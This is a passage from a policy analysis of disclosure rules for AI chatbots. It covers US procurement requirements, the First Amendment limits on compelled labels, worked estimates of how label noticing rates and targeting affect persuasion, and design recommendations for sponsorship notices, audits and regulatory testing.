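Under the memo, agencies must ask every vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested (often called a model card), and user guides. The vendor must also give users a way to report answers that break the two principles. An agency can ask for more, including details of training and content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, tools for overseeing the model, and any changes a reseller has made to another company's model. The Energy Department's clause also entitles the government to information about system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour.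 That amounts to an intent disclosure to the buyer, which users may not see.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for their documents, so a vendor could supply generic answers. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and complaints about biased answers usually go to the vendor. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigns for independent evaluations and public registers of the AI systems that agencies buy.

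The Energy Department's clause only partly answers this criticism. It provides for government approval of the test questions, but the contractor runs the tests and supplies summary results on request. Self-evaluation is a particular problem when measuring political slant, because different tests can rank the same models in different orders. A vendor could honestly report the results of whichever test made its model look most neutral.

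### Free speech and a public ideology label

None of these three measures would give the public an ideology label, and neither would the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill introduced in June to identify AI-generated content. There may be a proposal for such a label elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year, and *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on another Senate transparency bill in September.

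In the United States, a mandatory ideology label would also face a constitutional obstacle, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually require a strong justification for compelled speech, but they apply an easier test to some commercial disclosures.

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The case involved a lawyer who had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs.

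In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court applied these limits to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court found that the *Zauderer* test didn't apply, because the notice concerned services that the clinics did not provide and abortion was a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres only had to disclose the plain fact that they were unlicensed, but the Court rejected this notice too. California had not shown that the harm it wanted to prevent was more than hypothetical, and the notice had to appear in advertisements in as many as 13 languages.

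A California law required social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found this part of the law likely unconstitutional because it would make companies express views on controversial questions. California later agreed not to enforce it.

A funder's name fits the *Zauderer* test much better than a rating of slant. "This airline paid for the recommendation" describes the company's own service, can be checked against the company's accounts, and prevents an obvious kind of deception. A rating such as "This assistant leans left" depends on the raters' choice of test, so a law requiring it would force the company to publish a disputed opinion about itself. A dated test score would be more factual, but the government would still have to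 choose the test, and companies could reasonably object to that choice.

A quotation from a system prompt should also count as factual, although companies might argue that it reveals trade secrets. A notice that called the same instructions "manipulative" would be harder to defend.

Courts do not always uphold funder disclosure rules. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that political advertisements name their sponsors. But in 2019 a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from making news websites publish details of who had bought political advertisements on them. The judges were concerned that the law burdened publishers as well as advertisers. A law that required an assistant's operator to disclose its own contracts would be easier to defend than one that made it investigate everyone whose material it used.

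These limits apply to government mandates. A private rater can publish its opinion of a chatbot's politics, and a company can choose to display it. The government also has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, though still within limits. This may help explain why the federal rule on ideology applies to purchases and not to every chatbot.

### How much protection a label could give

Even if a label survives a court challenge, it protects only the people who notice it. The intent disclosure in the British experiment cut persuasion by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, from the 13.1 points measured with an identity label alone. The table combines this measured reduction with assumed noticing rates, on the further assumption that the disclosure has its full effect on people who notice it and none on the rest.

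| Assumed noticing rate | Average persuasion prevented (points) | Average persuasion remaining (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 35% | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 12.4 |

For 90% of users to notice a label, it would probably have to appear on a screen they can't skip. The 35% rate is close to the share of people who noticed YouTube's first grey label for state-funded channels, and the 10% rate is slightly below the estimate for Twitter's grey tags. If the disclosure worked only on participants who could recall it, its effect on them was about 8.6 points, and the results for noticing rates of 90%, 35% and 10% become 7.7, 3.0 and 0.9 points.

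Getting more users to notice a label isn't always better, because the label can also put them off sound answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 90 are sound and 10 are slanted, and users accept 80% of each kind, or 72 sound answers and 8 slanted ones. If a general label cuts all acceptance by a fifth, to 64%, users accept 57.6 sound answers and 6.4 slanted ones. The label has then prevented 1.6 acceptances of slanted answers and lost 14.4 acceptances of sound ones.

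All the inputs in this example are assumptions, but the ratio of loss to gain depends only on the assumption that one answer in ten is slanted. A label that reduces acceptance equally for every answer would lead users to reject nine more sound answers for each slanted one it stops them from accepting. It would be worth having only if accepting a slanted answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That could be true of advice about a payday loan, but probably not of a restaurant recommendation.

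A label that appears only on the affected answers changes the result. The table compares the general label with three specific ones.

| Label | Slanted answers labelled (of 10) | Sound answers labelled (of 90) | Slanted acceptances prevented | Sound acceptances lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 10 | 90 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| On slanted answers only | 10 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Misses 2 slanted answers, flags 9 sound ones | 8 | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
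| Same errors, but halves acceptance of labelled answers | 8 | 9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

In the third row, the label wrongly flags only a tenth of the sound answers, yet it still does slightly more harm than good if both kinds of mistake matter equally. The stronger wording in the last row increases the benefit and the harm by the same factor. A higher noticing rate would do the same, so bigger type can't make a poorly targeted label do more good than harm.

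### What a mandate would have to specify

A disclosure rule should therefore first specify what triggers a notice. The notice should appear when a payment or instruction affects the answer on the screen, not whenever a company has sponsors. The operator's records are the best basis for deciding this, since they show who paid for what. Software that had to infer hidden tactics from the text of a conversation performed very poorly in the DISARM study. The bill's internal register would supply such records, but its third trigger should exclude ordinary licences for news and data and include an operator's promotion of its own products, which can mislead users in much the same way.

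A payment does not prove that an answer is slanted. A sponsored hotel may be the best choice, and a label would then make some users reject good advice. A lawmaker could accept that loss because users can't easily find out about the payment themselves. The loss should be smaller if the label describes the payment precisely, since users can then check the particular claim the payment might have affected.

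A label should name the sponsor and state what the sponsor gets. A user who reads "Lender A pays us to suggest its loans" knows which recommendation to doubt, but "includes sponsored content" doesn't identify it. In the ChatGPT experiment, only the warnings that named a direction of bias reduced persuasion. A rule should also require the name of whoever controls the sponsor, as the EU does for political advertisements, so that companies can't conceal their role by using vaguely named groups.

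A notice could also recommend a safeguard, such as asking for a price table. But advice is harder to defend as purely factual than a sponsor's name, so a US law might do better to leave such advice to consumer groups.

Good evidence supports the bill's rule that the notice must come with or before the content, since sponsorship labels damaged credibility most when people saw them only afterwards. Agents need a further rule, because a user who tells one to book a flight may never read a recommendation. In that case, the notice should appear when the agent asks for permission to pay. The European guidelines already recommend that agents identify themselves as AI at key steps such as authorisation, and a rule on sponsors could require notices at the same steps. If the agent has permission to buy without asking, the user would need to learn about paid preferences when granting that permission.

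Voice assistants raise a different problem because a listener can't glance back at a label. The European guidelines recommend a spoken statement at the start, with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate, and a tone alone isn't enough under them. A sponsorship statement at the start could come long before the recommendation it concerns, so a short sentence immediately before the recommendation would be better. The bill bans audio effects that make a spoken notice less noticeable, such as lower volume, and regulations should make clear that the ban includes speeding up the notice.

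Auditing matters more for sponsorship notices than for AI notices. Anyone can open an app and check whether it says it is an AI, but an answer without a sponsorship notice looks the same whether the company had no sponsor or hid one. This would also make it hard for users to bring the private lawsuits that the bill allows. A regulator would need access to the register, the contracts, past versions of the system prompt, and a copy of the assistant without the sponsor's instructions for comparison. The bill would let the FTC use its existing powers, but it doesn't provide for regular audits or make the register public. Publishing at least the sponsors' names would let journalists and rival companies look for missing notices.

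Finally, a regulator should test a notice before requiring it. The EU adopted Article 50 in 2024, two years before Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice of the kind it requires. The US bill would give the FTC 180 days to issue regulations and would require new ones every three years. That schedule leaves time for experiments, but the bill doesn't require them. Evidence from such tests could also help a rule survive in court, since California lost in *NIFLA* partly because it had not shown a real harm.

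A useful test would measure trust and, separately, whether users accept sound answers and whether they accept slanted ones. It would need to run for several weeks to see whether people stop noticing the label. It would also need to let the operator rewrite the system prompt in response to the label.

The test would also have to be large. The book experiment, with about 400 people in each group, was too small to confirm a 5.7-point drop in sponsored choices. A test would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A regulator could afford that, and a company with millions of users could recruit that many people in a day.
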